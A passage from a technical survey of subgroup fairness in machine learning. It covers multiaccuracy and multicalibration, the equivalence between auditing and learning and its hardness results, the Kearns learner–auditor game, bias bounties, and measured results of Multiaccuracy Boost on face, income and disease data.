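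Calibrated multiaccuracy falls in between because it requires calibration only in the population as a whole, which allows coarser scores. A randomized predictor can round a score of 0.43 to 0.50 three times in ten and to 0.40 otherwise, which keeps the average at 0.43 and leaves multiaccuracy unaffected. Among people who receive 0.50, those rounded up partly offset those rounded down. Lu and colleagues choose the K scores so that the remaining calibration error is about 1/K². About 1/√ε scores are therefore enough, or ten for ε = 0.01. A deterministic predictor cannot round at random and needs about 50 scores in the same example, compared with 100 for multicalibration.

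Fixing the random choices in advance does not solve the problem, as an example from Noarov and Roth shows. Half the population always has the outcome and the other half never does, and the people within each half have identical files. A predictor gives each person in the first half a score of 2/3 with probability 2/3 and a score of 1/3 otherwise, with the probabilities swapped for the second half. This predictor is perfectly calibrated, but once each file has a fixed score of 1/3 or 2/3, the calibration error is at least 1/6. Random scores have drawbacks too, since a lender could give identical applicants different scores and the predictor is harder to audit.

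The row for optimization routines is closest to practice, because regression and tree-fitting programs search a class without listing its members. Okoroafor shows that the larger data requirement is unavoidable when d is at least about 1/ε and the learner makes a reasonable number of calls to the routine. In the hard cases, a few informative tests are mixed with a huge number of random ones. The routine can always return a random test that fits at least as well, so the learner has to discover the pattern from the outcomes. The much higher figures for earlier boosting methods are guarantees converted from other measures of error, and those methods may need far less data on ordinary problems.

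Checking a finished predictor for multicalibration does not take many fewer labeled examples than learning one. For a predictor with m different scores, Okoroafor proves that on the order of (d + m)/ε² examples are enough to estimate its multicalibration error to within ε, although the computation can be very slow. With 100 scores, d = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is 1.1 million examples. A regulator with a few thousand labeled cases can still test a short list of large groups, but cannot rely on this bound to confirm multicalibration to within 0.01.

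## When no efficient search can find the biased subgroup

The amount of labeled data an audit needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but the search time can grow with the number itself. Suppose a lender's files have 50 yes-or-no fields, and a group is any combination that requires "yes" in some fields, requires "no" in others and ignores the rest. There are 3⁵⁰ such groups, or about 7 × 10²³. The natural logarithm is only about 55, but an auditor that checked a billion groups per second would need 23 million years. A practical auditor has to find the biased group without checking every group, and for many classes of groups, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can guarantee that.

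### Why auditing is a learning problem

A weak agnostic learner for a class C receives people with labels between −1 and 1. If some test in C has an average product with the labels above a threshold ρ, the learner returns a function whose average product with the labels is above a smaller threshold τ. "Agnostic" means the labels need not follow any rule in C, and "weak" means τ may be far below ρ.

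If the labels are a predictor's residuals, this learner is an auditor for multiaccuracy. Conversely, anyone with an auditor that never missed a biased group could use it to learn from any yes-or-no labels. If a predictor gives everyone a score of 0.50, its residual is −0.5 for every "yes" and +0.5 for every "no", so a test that correlates with the residual also correlates with the labels once its sign is flipped.

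Kearns and colleagues prove this equivalence for audits of acceptance rates. Their auditor sees people's protected attributes and the classifier's decisions, and it may not even know what other data the classifier uses. They measure unfairness to a group by multiplying its share of the population by the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. If the classifier accepts half of all people, someone who guesses its decisions from group membership alone is right for a fraction

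1/2 + 2 × (group's share) × (gap)

of them. In the earlier example of a classifier that accepts only black men and white women, black women are a quarter of the population and their acceptance rate is 0.5 below average. Guessing "reject" for black women and "accept" for everyone else is therefore right 75 percent of the time.

The group treated most unfairly is thus the one that best predicts the decisions, so a learner that looks for the best predictor will find it. Conversely, anyone with a learning problem can give its labels to an auditor as if they were a classifier's decisions, and the group the auditor reports will predict those labels better than chance. The same argument applies to false positive rates when it is restricted to people who do not have the outcome.

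### The equivalence for multicalibration

Multicalibration takes more work because the learner has to find errors at particular scores. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use a weak agnostic learner as follows:

1. Take the people whose scores lie in one interval, and correct their average score if it is wrong.
2. Label each of them with half their residual, and label everyone else 0.
3. Run the learner on these labels, and again on the same labels with their signs flipped.
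4. If it returns a function h, use a small multiple of h to correct the scores in that interval, and start again.

In the lender's second predictor, 150 applicants have a score of 0.70. This score is correct on average, but it is 0.10 too high for the 50 in S and 0.05 too low for the other 100. A test that is +1 on S and −1 elsewhere gains 50 × 0.05 from the members of S and 100 × 0.025 from the others. The average gain over 1,000 applicants is 0.005, which equals the 50 people's share of all applicants times their bias. Step 1 is necessary because the test is not zero outside S, so if the scores in the interval were wrong on average, errors outside S could cancel those inside.

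The function h does not have to belong to the class or describe a group. Subtracting a multiple of h still moves the scores closer to the true probabilities, which limits the number of calls to the learner.

For the opposite direction, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues train a multicalibrated predictor on the labels of a learning problem, with scores between −1 and 1, and guess each label from the sign of its score. If a test in the class correlates with the labels, the scores must reflect that correlation, so they cannot all be near zero. When the best test has a correlation of ρ with the labels, the guesses have a correlation of at least ρ/4 − 4α, provided the groups are not too small. With ρ = 0.20 and α = 0.01, this lower bound is 0.01, which is small but enough for a weak learner.

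A multiaccurate predictor may be useless for this purpose. For example, the scores of the model that reads the guarantor field backwards contain no information about who repays, although one field alone predicts 75 percent of outcomes. Casacuberta and colleagues show that such predictors exist for any reasonable class if pseudorandom functions exist. Anyone with a secret key can compute these functions easily, but no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish their outputs from coin flips.

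Blanc proves, however, that multiaccuracy is equivalent to a slightly weakened form of the best possible learning in a narrower task, where the true labels follow a rule in the class but a fraction η of the recorded labels are wrong. The equivalence depends on making decisions at random, with probabilities equal to the scores, because a learner that must give each person a fixed decision can be forced to an error of 2η, about twice the error of random decisions.

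### Simple groups that are hard to find

Because of the equivalence, results about the difficulty of learning also apply to auditing. Kearns and colleagues conclude that no polynomial-time auditor can succeed on every population when the groups are defined by combinations of yes-or-no attributes. The same is true when each group consists of the people whose weighted sum of features exceeds a cutoff, known as a linear threshold. Both conclusions rest on standard but unproven assumptions in complexity theory.

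Hébert-Johnson and colleagues add that, under cryptographic assumptions, the time to learn a multicalibrated predictor must in general grow at least as fast as |C|ᵗ for some fixed t above zero. Checking every group corresponds to t = 1. The theorem does not specify t, which matters in practice. For a class of 7 × 10²³ groups, t = 1/2 would mean about 8 × 10¹¹ steps, which a computer can manage, but t = 0.9 would mean about 3 × 10²¹.

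These results allow the features to have any distribution, so an auditor might do better on well-behaved data. The standard test case has independent features that each follow a bell curve. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, 2024) gives the first efficient approximation method for a nontrivial class of combined groups in this setting. The method covers homogeneous halfspaces, each containing the half of the population whose weighted sum of features is above average. The paper also shows that if the cutoff can be any value, not just the average, no polynomial-time auditor can guarantee anything useful, even on bell-curve data.

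*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, April 2026) extends that paper's negative result to homogeneous halfspaces. It shows that no polynomial-time auditor can always find a group whose unfairness is within 1/(log d)^c of the maximum, for any c > 1/2, where d is the number of features. Nor can such an auditor always find a group with even a 1/poly(d) fraction of the maximum unfairness.

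| Groups | Features | Efficient search with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of yes-or-no attributes | Any distribution | None |
| Weighted sum above any cutoff | Any distribution | None |
| Weighted sum above any cutoff | Bell curve | None |
| Weighted sum above average | Bell curve | Only for biases of a fixed size |

The last row shows why the positive and negative results are consistent. In Huang and Juba's hard cases, the unfairness shrinks as the number of features, d, grows, so if their assumption holds, an efficient method can be reliable only for biases that do not shrink. They also show that at tolerances near 1/√(d log d), the running time must grow almost exponentially with d. These results all give growth rates without constants, so a lender cannot use them to determine whether an audit with 50 features is feasible.

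### What a hidden group looks like

Huang and Juba's proof uses a classifier whose decisions form stripes. A secret weighted sum of the features places each person on a line. The classifier accepts everyone in one thin stripe, rejects everyone in the next and keeps alternating, with a little noise at the edges. People's positions on the line follow a bell curve, which falls away from the middle, so on the positive side each accepted stripe holds slightly more people than the rejected stripe just beyond it. If the stripes are a tenth of a standard deviation wide and the noise is negligible, the classifier accepts about 52 percent of people on the positive side and 48 percent on the negative side.

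Without the secret weights, these decisions look like coin flips. An auditor that could tell the difference could also solve a problem called learning with errors. The solver receives random vectors, each paired with a number, and must decide whether the numbers are random or were computed by taking each vector's inner product with a secret vector, adding a small error, and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. Cryptographers widely believe that this takes nearly exponential time and have built encryption schemes on that belief.

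The earlier proof compared two parallel cutoffs with a thin band between them. At least one cutoff had to lie away from the average, so it did not cover homogeneous halfspaces. Huang and Juba instead break the stripes into waves and directly calculate how many extra acceptances fall on one side of the average.

### Weak patterns that more rounds cannot recover

An auditor may reliably find strong patterns and still miss weak ones. Suppose a learner finds a pattern whenever some test in the class has a correlation above α with the labels. Running it in a correction loop makes a predictor multiaccurate to within any tolerance slightly above α. Casacuberta and colleagues show that such a learner cannot, in general, achieve a tolerance below α/2. Assuming that pseudorandom functions exist, they construct a class that has such a learner but for which no efficient algorithm can achieve a tolerance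 below α/2.

For α = 0.10, the construction splits the population into a large part with 90 percent of people and a small part with the other 10 percent. Each test in the class has its own secret key. In the large part, the test's values encode the key with an error-correcting code, so a reader can recover it even when many of the symbols are wrong. In the small part, the test is a pseudorandom function with that key.

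The small part can contribute at most 0.10 to a test's correlation with the labels. Any higher correlation must come partly from the large part, where the learner can decode the key. But suppose the outcomes in the large part are coin flips, while those in the small part follow the test exactly. The correlation is then exactly 0.10, and the outcomes in the large part contain no information about the key. No efficient algorithm can distinguish the outcomes in the small part from coin flips, so such an algorithm's scores there are off by about 0.5 on average. The test's value is therefore about 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05, or α/2.

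It is an open question in general whether efficient methods can reach tolerances between α/2 and α. They can when α = 1, because giving everyone a score of 0.50 always achieves a tolerance of 1/2.

The same construction shows that running a learner repeatedly does not make it more sensitive. Boosting can combine many weak findings into an accurate predictor, but in general it cannot turn a learner that detects only correlations of at least 0.10 into one that detects correlations of 0.05. If a lender sets the tolerance below what the auditor can detect, the loop may stop while biases larger than the tolerance remain.

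### When measuring the error is harder than removing it

A regulator may want to know how far someone else's predictor is from multicalibration. Okoroafor shows that for some classes, measuring this distance is computationally harder than training a multicalibrated predictor from scratch.

The search is difficult because the multicalibration error adds the sizes of the biases at all the scores for each test, then takes the largest sum over all tests. In S, the lender's second predictor is too low at 0.30 and too high at 0.70, so the two biases have to be counted with opposite signs. An optimization routine can find the best test once every score has a fixed sign. But the number of sign patterns doubles with each additional score, and a predictor with 100 scores has about 10³⁰ of them.

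Okoroafor proves that estimating the error to within a small constant factor is NP-hard, even for classes in which the routine finds the best test in time proportional to the size of its input. The proof encodes MAX-CUT, the well-known hard problem of dividing the nodes of a network into two sides so that as many links as possible run between them. Each node becomes a score, each choice of signs becomes a division of the nodes, and the best test collects the links that cross between the two sides.

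A learner avoids this problem because it chooses the scores itself. With K + 1 possible scores, Okoroafor's algorithm controls the biases for fewer than 4(K + 1) fixed sign patterns, which is enough to keep the error small for all the others.

For a predictor with 100 scores, the regulator can still estimate the error to within a factor of 10, plus a small allowance for sampling error, using fewer than 400 calls to the routine. Alternatively, the regulator can use 200 calls to estimate the swap error, a stricter measure that allows a different test at each score. The swap error is never smaller than the ordinary error, so a low value is good evidence that the predictor is close to multicalibrated. A high value is less informative, because the swap error can exceed the ordinary error by a factor as large as the number of scores.

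### What a clean audit certifies

When an auditor finds a biased subgroup, anyone can check the bias on new cases without having to trust the auditor. Kearns and colleagues call such a subgroup a certificate of unfairness. The check is the same whether the subgroup came from a decision tree, a guess or a customer's complaint.

An audit that finds no biased group provides no comparable certificate that the class contains none. The learner may have missed one, and the hardness results imply that in general no efficient check can tell whether it did. A clean audit therefore shows only that this auditor found nothing above α in these data.

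The exception is a class of subgroups small enough to search completely. With 50 yes-or-no fields, there are about 3.8 million combinations of at most four answers, and an ordinary computer can check them all. If the sample is large enough, a clean result covers all of these groups, but not combinations of five or more answers. A lender can also run a regression or tree auditor, which looks for more complicated patterns but isn't guaranteed to find them.

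Kearns and colleagues respond to the hardness results by noting that boosting, logistic regression and neural networks regularly learn patterns that are intractable in the worst case. The equivalence between auditing and learning also holds for each population separately, so a method that solves the learning problem on a particular dataset also solves the audit on it. For this reason, they used fast regression methods as auditors in their experiments. However, a method's success at predicting outcomes is only indirect evidence that it can predict residuals, because the original model may already have captured the easy patterns.

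The reply is weakest when a vendor has built the predictor to pass the audit. In an audit of acceptance rates, the decisions are the labels, so the vendor controls what the auditor has to learn. Huang and Juba's stripes show that the audit can be hard even with ordinary features, because all the difficulty lies in the decisions. A vendor who knows that the inspector uses a linear auditor may not need cryptography, since it can hide the errors by arranging them in a checkerboard of race and gender.

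A vendor can hide a bias only if it affects a group that nobody has thought to check, because an inspector who computes that group's average directly will find it. Residual audits are harder to evade than audits of acceptance rates, because the vendor does not control the outcomes. Suppose everyone has a 50 percent chance of repaying, and the vendor assigns scores of 0.60 and 0.40 in alternating secret stripes. A linear auditor that searches the whole population will find almost nothing. But if it searches the people scored above 1/2 separately, as Kim and colleagues' method does, it will find that their scores are 0.10 too high.

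## Other correction loops: a learner–auditor game and bias bounties

The loops described so far use an auditor to find bias in a model's scores and then adjust those scores. Two related loops change what the auditor looks for or who the auditor is. In a game designed by Kearns and colleagues, the auditor looks for groups with unequal error rates, and a learner retrains the classifier in response. In a bias bounty, anyone may act as the auditor but must submit a fix along with the problem they report.

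### Equal error rates as a target

A false positive is a "yes" for someone who does not have the outcome, such as an approved applicant who defaults. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who get a "yes". Kearns and colleagues measure unfairness in this rate much as they do for acceptance rates. They multiply the share of the population who belong to a group and do not have the outcome by the gap between the group's false positive rate and the overall rate. A classifier passes the audit if this product is below a chosen limit for every group in the class.

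Even correct scores can fail. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups and gives each applicant a score of 0.80 or 0.20. In both groups, exactly 80 percent of applicants with the high score and 20 percent of those with the low score repay, and nothing else in the files helps predict who will. The lender approves everyone with the high score.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
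| Score 0.80 (approved) | 800 | 200 |
| Score 0.20 (refused) | 200 | 800 |
| Would repay | 680 | 320 |
| Would default | 320 | 680 |
| Defaulters approved | 160 (50%) | 40 (6%) |
| Repayers refused | 40 (6%) | 160 (50%) |
| Wrong decisions | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |

Group A's false positive rate is 30 points above the overall rate of 20 percent. Its defaulters make up 16 percent of all applicants, so the unfairness is 0.16 × 0.30 = 0.048. A residual audit would find nothing to correct, because the scores are right in both groups at both values. Removing bias from predictions therefore does not equalize error rates.

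### The game between learner and auditor

The goal is the classifier with the fewest errors among those that keep the unfairness to every group within the limit. Kearns and colleagues treat this as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The learner chooses a classifier, and the auditor chooses a group or passes. The learner tries to minimize, and the auditor to maximize, the quantity

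error rate + C × (unfairness to the chosen group − limit),

where C is a fixed penalty. If the auditor passes, only the error rate counts. The auditor's best move is to name the group with the greatest unfairness if it is over the limit, and otherwise to pass.

The learner's best reply is an ordinary training run in which some mistakes count more than others. Suppose a group's false positive rate is too high and the group makes up a fraction p of the people without the outcome. A false positive inside the group then counts as 1 + C(1 − p) mistakes, and one outside it counts as 1 − Cp. With C = 10 and p = 0.10, a false positive counts as ten mistakes inside the group and zero outside it.

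Both players take the history of the game into account, because a learner that reacted only to the auditor's latest finding could shift the unfairness from one group to another forever. The result is a mixture of all the classifiers trained during the game. To decide a case, the lender picks one of them at random, so two applicants with identical files can get different decisions.

If the game is close enough to equilibrium that neither player could improve its result by more than ν by playing differently, the mixture's error rate is within 2ν of the lowest possible under the limit. Its unfairness to any group then exceeds the limit by at most (1 + 2ν)/C.

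Kearns and colleagues give two algorithms for the game. The one with the stronger guarantee uses a technique called Follow the Perturbed Leader, in which the learner adds random noise to the losses accumulated over past rounds before each training run. The number of rounds it needs grows polynomially, in proportion to √n/ν⁴ for n examples. But with 1,994 examples and 95 percent confidence, their formula gives 6.6 million rounds for ν = 0.1 and 66 billion for ν = 0.01, and each round requires many training runs.

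The simpler way is Fictitious Play, in which each player gives the best reply to the average of the other's past moves. Each round takes one training run and one audit, with no randomness. However, the method is guaranteed to converge only in the limit, with no polynomial bound on the number of rounds. Both guarantees also assume a perfect learner and a perfect auditor, which no efficient algorithm can provide in general.

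### Tests of the game

Kearns and colleagues tried Fictitious Play on Communities and Crime, a public dataset of 1,994 US communities in the 1990s, using linear regression in place of both perfect players. The learner used 122 features to predict whether a community was among the 30 percent with the most violent crime. The auditor used 18 protected attributes, mostly about race, such as the percentage of Black residents, the average income of each racial group and the makeup of the police force. It could select any group defined as the communities where a weighted sum of these attributes exceeded a cutoff.

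Error and unfairness had mostly settled after 6,000 to 8,000 rounds. Varying the limit produced a range of classifiers. At one end, the error rate was about 12 percent and the unfairness was 0.025. That much unfairness could mean a 25-point gap for a group whose low-crime communities are a tenth of the total. At the other end, the auditor found no unfairness, but the error rate was about 21 percent, compared with 30 percent for calling every community low-crime.

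The theorem explains little of these results because the experiment used C = 10. At that value, even an exact equilibrium may exceed the limit by 0.10, which is about four times the unconstrained classifier's unfairness.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, repeated the test on four datasets.

| Dataset | Cases | Protected attributes | Result |
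|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18 | Unfairness fell from 0.026 to under 0.005 as the error rate rose from 12 to 16 percent |
| Law School (passing the bar exam) | 2,053 | 4 | Each reduction in unfairness cost about the same accuracy |
| Adult (income above $50,000) | 2,021 | 3 | The error rate was still swinging after about 180,000 rounds |
| Student (course performance) | 396 | 5 | Unfairness fell to zero as the error rate rose by about 2 points |

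They also trained classifiers with an older method that equalizes false positive rates for one attribute at a time. On every dataset except Law School, these classifiers remained much less fair to subgroups than those trained with the game. Gerrymandering like that in the example of black men and white women can therefore arise from ordinary training, even when nobody designs the classifier to hide unfairness.

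Because the auditor is only a regression, it may miss the worst group. To check it, Kearns and colleagues exhaustively searched 400 groups of communities defined only by their percentages of white and Black residents. At first, 61 percent of these groups had an unfairness above 0.02, and mostly white communities had too many false positives. By round 7, mostly Black communities had too many instead, and by round 13 the pattern had switched back. The swings then shrank, and by round 1,301 the unfairness was below 0.0028 in all 400 groups. Searching exhaustively is impractical with all 18 attributes. All the results come from the training data, so they don't measure how equal the error rates would be in new communities.

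### Should error rates be equal?

Equalizing the false positive rates of groups A and B would make the lender's decisions less accurate. The way to raise B's rate to A's 50 percent with the fewest added errors is to approve 375 of B's 800 low scorers, of whom 300 will default. This raises the overall error rate from 20 to 31 percent, and the lender still refuses 27 percent of B's repayers, compared with 6 percent of A's.

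The year-ahead rain forecast of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues shows the conflict more starkly. Rounded to yes or no, it predicts rain every day for city A and never for city B, which is right on 16 of the 20 days. But it is wrong about every dry day in A and none in B. Since nobody can tell dry days from wet ones a year ahead, the forecaster can equalize the error rates on dry days only by predicting rain equally often in both cities. Any such forecast is right on only ten of the 20 days on average. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude that where outcomes are hard to predict, unequal error rates are not necessarily a sign of discrimination.

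They expect the problem to get worse when error rates must be equal across many subgroups. Suppose the strongest students in one population apply to engineering and the strongest in another apply to business. Forcing equal error rates within each field would then be unfair to qualified applicants from both populations, even if the original predictions were balanced overall.

The same lender can illustrate the case for equal error rates. Half of the people in B who would have repaid get no loan, even though their scores were correct given what the lender had on file. If the file recorded only group membership, the correct scores would be 0.68 for everyone in A and 0.32 for everyone in B, and the lender would refuse all 320 people in B who would have repaid. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that multicalibration may guarantee little when data are this limited. They also grant that a defender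 of equal error rates can reply "yes, and purposely so!" to the complaint that such rates contradict the true probabilities.

A residual audit cannot detect bias in the records themselves, which can be another reason to compare rates between groups. Balakrishnan (2022), in *Beyond the Frontier*, gives the example of a hiring tool that Amazon trained on past applicants who had been hired. Most of Amazon's engineers were men, and the tool learned to discriminate against women. Comparing acceptance rates can reveal the problem because it ignores the recorded outcomes, but comparing false positive rates may not, since the old hiring decisions determine who counts as a false positive. Balakrishnan prefers causal definitions of fairness, which might let gender affect a hiring score through a candidate's field of study but not through marital status.

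Which side is more convincing depends on the use. A weather forecast or a genetic test helps people most when its probabilities are right, and equalizing its error rates would mislead them. With loans and jobs, a refusal harms the applicant and the records may reflect earlier exclusion, so there is more reason to give up some accuracy for more equal error rates. Kearns and colleagues leave it to experts in the field and people with a stake in the decision to choose a point on the trade-off curve.

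### Bias bounties

Kearns and Roth, two of the game's designers, later worked on a loop with a different goal, the lowest achievable error in every group. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022) argue that equalizing errors can make some groups worse off without making any group better off. In the lender's case, equalizing errors raises B's error rate from 20 to 42.5 percent and leaves A's at 20. It also gives 375 more people in B a loan, which some would count as a benefit. The three researchers acknowledge that when the training data is corrupted, fairness constraints can undo some of the damage and even improve accuracy.

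The model for their scheme is the bug bounty, in which software companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Twitter ran a bias bounty on its image-cropping algorithm in 2021, with written entries and human judges. Globus-Harris and colleagues replace the judges with a calculation. A participant submits a pair of programs: g, which decides whether a person belongs to the group, and h, a model for the people in it. The organizer accepts the pair if, on held-out data,

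share of people in g × (current model's loss in g − h's loss in g) ≥ 3ε/4.

The loss is a number between 0 and 1, such as the error rate, and ε is the tolerance. With ε = 0.01, a submission for a group that makes up a tenth of the population has to lower that group's error rate by at least 7.5 percentage points.

Requiring g prevents participants from cherry-picking cases that the model happened to get wrong, and requiring h prevents them from claiming a reward for a group that no model can classify well, such as blurry photographs.

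This test catches an error that the earlier multiaccuracy audit missed. The model that reads the guarantor field backwards is wrong about the half of applicants who have either a steady job or savings but not both. A participant can submit this group with the rule "approve everyone". That rule is wrong for only half of the group, so the improvement is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The choice of loss matters, however. In the running example, the members of S have a score of 0.30 although half of them repay. No new model can lower the error rate in S, because any prediction is wrong for half of its members. Squared error reflects the bias, but correcting the score to 0.50 lowers it by only 0.10 × 0.20² = 0.004, which is too little to meet ε = 0.01.

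### How a submission becomes part of the model

The organizer puts each accepted pair at the front of a list. To classify someone, the updated model first runs the newest g. If the person belongs to that group, the matching h makes the prediction. Otherwise, the model runs the next older g. People who belong to none of the groups get the original model's prediction.

Each accepted pair lowers the overall loss by exactly the group's share times the improvement within the group. With enough held-out data, the true value of this product is at least ε/2 for every accepted pair. The loss starts at 1 or less, so by the same argument as for Multiaccuracy Boost, the organizer can accept at most 2/ε pairs, or 200 for ε = 0.01. The tolerance isn't squared here, because the test measures the drop in loss directly. An organizer who pays in proportion to the improvement knows the maximum total payout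 in advance.

Reusing the held-out data for thousands of submissions risks the overfitting described earlier. The scheme limits this by telling participants only whether it accepted a pair. It can accept only a few pairs, so participants can see relatively few different sequences of replies. The number of examples needed is 65 × ln(2U/δ)/ε³, where U is the number of submissions and δ is the allowed chance of failure. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, going from 1,000 submissions to a million raises this number by only about 65 percent. But even 1,000 submissions require about 690 million examples, so real bounties have to run without the full guarantee.

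A later patch can harm an earlier group if the two groups overlap. A new model for the self-employed might be better for them on average but worse for young self-employed people, which could undo an earlier patch for the young. After each acceptance, the algorithm tests every earlier version of the whole model on every group already on the list, as if someone had submitted that group and version as a pair. If an old version passes the test, the algorithm adds an entry that sends the group back to that version. Restoring only the group's original patch could lose improvements that other patches made to its predictions in the meantime.

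These repairs also lower the overall loss, so they count toward the limit of 2/ε. They keep a group's loss from rising above its lowest past value by more than ε divided by the group's share of the population. With ε = 0.01, the loss of a group that makes up a tenth of the population can still rise by 0.10. For a group of 1 percent, the allowed rise is 1, which gives no protection.

In simulations on US census data, repairs were common, and the order of submissions affected the results. When Globus-Harris and colleagues submitted models for 11 demographic groups in New York in two different orders, the final overall error rates differed by only 0.04 points, but the error rates for Black people differed by 6.5 points.

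A program can also take the participants' place. Globus-Harris and colleagues train a model that answers "yes", "no" or "defer", where deferring leaves the decision to the current model. The new model gains a point for each mistake it corrects and loses one for each mistake it introduces. The people on whom it does not defer form the group g. On income data from 13 states, this search stopped after two to five rounds. Error rates for the 11 demographic groups were on average 1.8 percentage points higher with this search than with submitting a model for each group in turn.

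### Two trials with students

In spring 2022, 83 students in 36 teams at the University of Pennsylvania tried to improve models trained on census data. Each team worked on its own copy, and the organizers left out the protection against overfitting. One of the most successful teams had 15 updates accepted, which reduced the error rate from 27.96 to 16.68 percent. The first two updates were separate new models for men and women, and they produced 97 percent of the gain. Since these two groups include everyone, the team mainly replaced a weak model with better ones. The last update applied to 0.09 percent of people and lowered their error rate from 56 to 32 percent, but this improvement could easily be chance because the test set was reused.

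*Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger trial held the following spring. Over about a month, 139 students in 45 teams worked to improve a shared model that predicted incomes in the southern United States, using the records of 485,906 people. They submitted 6,914 pairs, nearly half of them from one team that had automated a brute-force search. Only 20 updates to the shared model succeeded. They came from 11 teams, and one team made the first seven.

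The shared model's final error was 17,010.49, slightly lower than the 17,012.32 of the best model built by a single team. (The paper calls these squared errors, but for annual incomes they make sense only as root-mean-square errors in dollars.) A difference of 0.01 percent in one competition is weak evidence that pooling submissions helps, especially since the shared model started from a fairly accurate predictor, while each team's own model started from a tree with a single split.

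People did better than programs at finding groups. The organizers accepted 25.8 percent of the updates that students devised by hand and 13.6 percent of the automated ones, excluding the brute-force team. But the students often confused a group's disadvantage in society with errors in the model. When they used sex to define a group, they chose women 96 percent of the time because they expected lower pay to make women's incomes harder to predict. A model trained on everyone has usually already learned such a large difference, so there is nothing to correct. Some groups were probably mistakes. For example, all 95 submissions based on hearing difficulty selected the people without one, perhaps because the census codes "no" as 2.

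The brute-force team also clogged the server, and Globus-Harris and colleagues recommend a daily limit on submissions. When they replayed the competition with a stricter acceptance threshold, the final model was less accurate, and with a looser one it overfitted. They suggest increasing rewards over time, because improvements get harder to find.

### What a bounty cannot repair

Participants can only improve the model on the organizer's data. If those data leave out part of a group, or lack the features needed to predict its outcomes, no submission can fix the problem. Globus-Harris and colleagues point out that a bounty can still help locate such problems. When many people have tried to improve the predictions for a group and its error rate remains high, the organizer has reason to collect better data about that group.

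Patches that depend on race or sex may also be illegal. US law on disparate treatment restricts the use of protected attributes in decisions, and Balakrishnan warns that the risk is greater here because the attribute determines which model a person gets. The organizer could refuse submissions that use such attributes, but that would leave some errors in place. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) describes the further objection that a company running a bounty on its own product has a conflict of interest and little incentive to act on the findings. Automatic patching removes some of the company's discretion, but the company still chooses the data, the loss and the tolerance.

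## Measured results on faces, income, health and deployed models

In 2018, Kim and colleagues, who developed Multiaccuracy Boost, first measured how well it works, using two collections of faces, census data about incomes and a simulated disease. They trained one neural network for each kind of prediction, corrected it with a separate audit set, and counted mistakes on people who were in neither the training data nor the audit set. They did not give the auditor anyone's race or gender or, in the disease test, anyone's age.

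### The developers' own tests

| Test | Group | Share of people | Error before | Error after correction | Error of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW+a faces | Everyone | 100% | 5.4% | 4.1% (4.9% from its parts) | 3.8% |
| | Women | 21.0% | 23.1% | 11.3% | 11.2% |
| | Black women | 2.1% | 20.4% | 8.2% | 11.6% |
| Parliamentary portraits | Everyone | 100% | 9.9% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| | Darker-skinned women | 21.4% | 39.8% | 12.5% | 6.8% |
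| | Lighter-skinned women | 23.2% | 5.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Income above $50,000 | Everyone | 100% | 19.3% | 14.7% | 19.7% |
| | White men | 62.9% | 24.9% | 18.3% | 25.3% |
| | Black women | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| Simulated disease | Everyone | 100% | 18.9% | 16.0% | 19.5% |
| | Older women | 15.0% | 36.8% | 26.5% | 37.6% |
| | Younger women | 24.6% | 24.9% | 22.7% | 29.3% |

The alternatives in the last column were trained on the same audit sets. For faces, the alternative is the original network with its last two layers retrained. For incomes and the disease, Kim and colleagues trained four new networks, one for each combination of gender with race or age.

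The 2018 paper swaps some population shares. It lists black men as 18.8 percent of LFW+a and non-black women as 2.7 percent, but black people make up only 4.9 percent of that collection and women 21.0 percent, so the two figures must be swapped. It also lists 90.3 percent of the people in the income data as black and 9.7 percent as white. Kim and colleagues corrected the income shares in the 2019 version and left out the LFW+a test. The error rates for incomes, portraits and the disease are the same in both versions.

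The portraits were the hardest test of a small audit set. Kim and colleagues used 855 portraits for the audit and 415 for the final count, which included about 88 portraits of darker-skinned women. The original network misclassified 35 of these women, the corrected one 11 and the retrained one 6. The drop from 35 to 11 is far too large to be luck, but the true error rate after correction could be anywhere from about 7 to 21 percent. Retraining's advantage over correction is less certain. Even if the retrained network fixed five of the corrected network's errors and added none, all five differences would fall in the same direction by chance once in 16 times.

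On LFW+a, however, correction did better than retraining for black women. Among the roughly 147 in the test set, mistakes fell from 30 to 12 with correction and to 17 with retraining. Kim and colleagues also repeated the portrait test with smaller audit sets. Correction improved relative to retraining as labels became scarcer, as one would expect with such a simple auditor.

### What the 2018 tests leave open

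The face network was trained on photographs of celebrities, where it was 98.4 percent accurate, and Kim and colleagues then tested it on official portraits. The audit portraits came from the same collection as the test portraits, so part of the gain may come from adapting the network to a new kind of picture. They suggest the method as a lightweight alternative to transfer learning, the usual name for such adaptation.

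The experiments also left out the simplest correction, which is to lower the score at which the network answers "woman". On both collections, the network mistook women for men far more often than the reverse. Lowering that score would also have reduced women's errors. It would have increased men's errors somewhat, but they also rose under Multiaccuracy Boost. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement required an auditor.

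The income test used 3,017 people for the audit and 15,060 to count mistakes, so its overall result is precise. But it is weak evidence about minorities, because white men account for about nine tenths of the reduction in mistakes. The test set had some 720 black women, and the correction fixed about two mistakes among them. The loop seems mainly to have improved a weak model. Kim and colleagues concede that poor training of their initial models may explain some of their findings, though they doubt that it explains all of them. The four separate networks were also a weak baseline, because the one for black women was trained on only about 145 people. A stronger baseline would have been the original network retrained on its own data plus the audit set.

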